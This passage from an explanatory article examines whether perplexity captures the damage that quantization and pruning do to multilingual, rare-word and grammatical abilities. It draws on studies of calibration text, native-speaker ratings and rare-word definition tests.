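Comparing each language's perplexity before and after compression avoids most of the problems of comparing perplexity between languages, although the increase still depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Rich morphology doesn't explain the pattern, since perplexity rose more for Chinese, which has almost no inflection, than for Russian, which is highly inflected. Thomas attributes the differences to the calibration text, because rounding that suits English may not suit the model's internal activity in other languages.

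A mostly English test set would hide the problem. If 95% of its tokens were English and 5% Arabic, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B would rise by a factor of 1.44 overall, barely more than on English alone. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), a study of calibration text in several languages, avoids this by measuring perplexity separately in ten languages, including isiXhosa and Zulu, where verbs and adjectives agree with nouns through a large system of prefixes.

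Larger models may be less vulnerable. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B with a milder form of quantization. Calibrating on English text did not disproportionately lower the model's scores on translated test questions, and calibrating in another language did not significantly improve them. The paper acknowledges that native speakers might still notice a difference in how natural the text sounds.

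Reducing a compressed model's loss in a language may not restore its abilities in that language. Thomas added a small correction for each language, trained on 256 texts with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Averaged over the eight languages other than English, the correction recovered 69% of the rise in perplexity for Llama but only 17% of the lost accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU. For Qwen, the figures were 63% and 28%.

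In another test with four languages, correcting only the first half of Llama's layers recovered more of the perplexity than correcting all of them, but less of the accuracy (9.5% instead of 17%). Thomas suggests that errors in early layers disrupt the later steps needed to answer a question, and that a small correction to the model's predictions can't undo this. MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning, so grammar may behave differently. A correction trained to predict ordinary Russian text could restore common endings long before it restored the ability to answer exam questions.

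The kind of text also matters within a single language. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on English financial tasks. After 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.49, slightly better than the 7.62 with another method, AWQ. But on questions that required calculations or financial knowledge, the model scored 57.2% with GPTQ and 61.0% with AWQ. Both methods used Wikipedia text for calibration, but GPTQ relies on it more directly when rounding the weights, which may have given it an advantage in the perplexity test.

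Ye and colleagues also observed a failure that appears only when a model generates text. Uncompressed models typically reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on fewer than 4% of the questions, while the most damaged pruned model did so on about 45%, usually because it was repeating itself or reasoning unproductively. Perplexity can't measure this directly, because it is calculated on text written by people.

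### What human raters noticed

Marchisio and colleagues asked people with native-level command of a language to compare answers from the original and quantized versions of a model. The raters saw both answers in random order, scored each on a five-point scale and then said which they preferred. The table shows results for a 103-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits with English calibration text.

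| Language | Change on automatic tests | Change according to people |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | −16.6% |
| Japanese | −1.7% | −16.0% |

This is often a sign that automatic evaluation has missed something. These tests covered multiple-choice questions, translation, and whether the model answered in the right language, but not perplexity, so the study can't show whether the loss would have reflected the damage.

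The team also deliberately made the prompts for the human evaluation harder than public tests, so some of the difference may reflect difficulty rather than what people notice. The two columns are not on exactly the same scale, because the human comparison used preferences between pairs of answers. With 150 prompts, the share of answers people prefer has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

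Marchisio and colleagues used automatic tests for Romanian, Turkish, Ukrainian and several other inflected languages, but their human raters worked only in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. The raters judged each answer as a whole, so a lower rating could reflect a factual error, a missed instruction or awkward phrasing. The results are a good reason to have native speakers check compressed models, but they don't show that quantization damages inflection.

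### Rare words and rare forms

The closest test of whether similar losses can accompany different damage uses English vocabulary. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested whether quantized models could define 429 rare words and use them in sentences. It also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine of the models. The table compares two of those nine before and after quantization to about 2.6 bits per weight.

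| | Granite 4.0 H 1B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 11.80 → 17.42 (+47.6%) | 7.71 → 11.16 (+44.7%) |
| Rare words defined correctly | 84% → 48% | 90% → 87% |
| Sentences that include the requested word | 91% → 89% | 95% → 91% |

Granite and Qwen had almost the same relative rise in perplexity, but Granite lost 43.6% of its correct definitions and Qwen only 3.6%. Across all nine models, though, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. The rise in perplexity was therefore a good guide to which models had lost more definitions, but not to the size of a particular model's loss.

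Models from the same family can also have similar perplexity but differ in how many rare words they define correctly. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 15.29 before compression and defined 67.8% of the rare words. The 3-billion-parameter model, compressed to 3 bits, had almost the same perplexity, 15.38, but defined only 47.1%. Both models use the same tokenizer and were tested on the same text, so their losses are directly comparable.

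The test text contains very few of these words. A typical word on the list occurs about once in five million words of English. Singh and colleagues calculated perplexity on only 51,200 tokens, in which all 429 words together should occur no more than about ten times, so losing their meanings would barely affect the average. Granite lost only 12% of its correct definitions of 100 common words, a drop that was not statistically significant. Among the rare words it had originally defined correctly, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third.

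Rare inflected forms could be vulnerable for the same reason, but a model can build a rare Turkish form from a familiar stem and regular suffixes, while it can't derive the definition of *dirge* from the word's parts. The closest grammatical equivalent to a definition is information that a model has to learn word by word, such as the gender of a rare Romanian noun whose ending doesn't reveal it. If compression erased that gender, the model could retain every adjective ending and still use the wrong one with that noun.

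The samples suggest that compression may damage meaning before grammar. After quantization, Granite no longer recognized *dirge*, a mournful song, as an English word, but it wrote the grammatical sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". This is weak evidence for inflected languages, because Singh and colleagues did not score the grammar of the sentences and English offers few opportunities for agreement errors.

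Their results also help explain why 6 bits was enough to harm the Romanian model. The standard 4-bit versions of models with at least one billion parameters showed no significant loss of definitions, but the two smallest models, with 0.35 and 0.5 billion parameters, lost 8% to 19% at 4 bits, depending on the version. The Romanian model is even smaller, with about a tenth as many parameters as the larger of these two.

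### When the loss misses damage

The loss is most likely to miss grammatical damage when the test text is in another language, when the damage affects rare forms, or when changes on different tokens cancel out. Nadăș and colleagues avoided the language problem by measuring the loss on Romanian fables. But the fables' narrow vocabulary makes damage to rare forms more likely to be missed. If a compressed model got the gender of a rare noun wrong, the loss would hardly change, because the test set almost never contains that noun.

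The researchers say they found grammatical damage in settings whose loss barely changed, and cancellation could have hidden that damage. The two compressed versions with published details are not examples of this, because the chosen pruning raised the loss by more than a quarter and the 6-bit model had both a higher loss and more errors.
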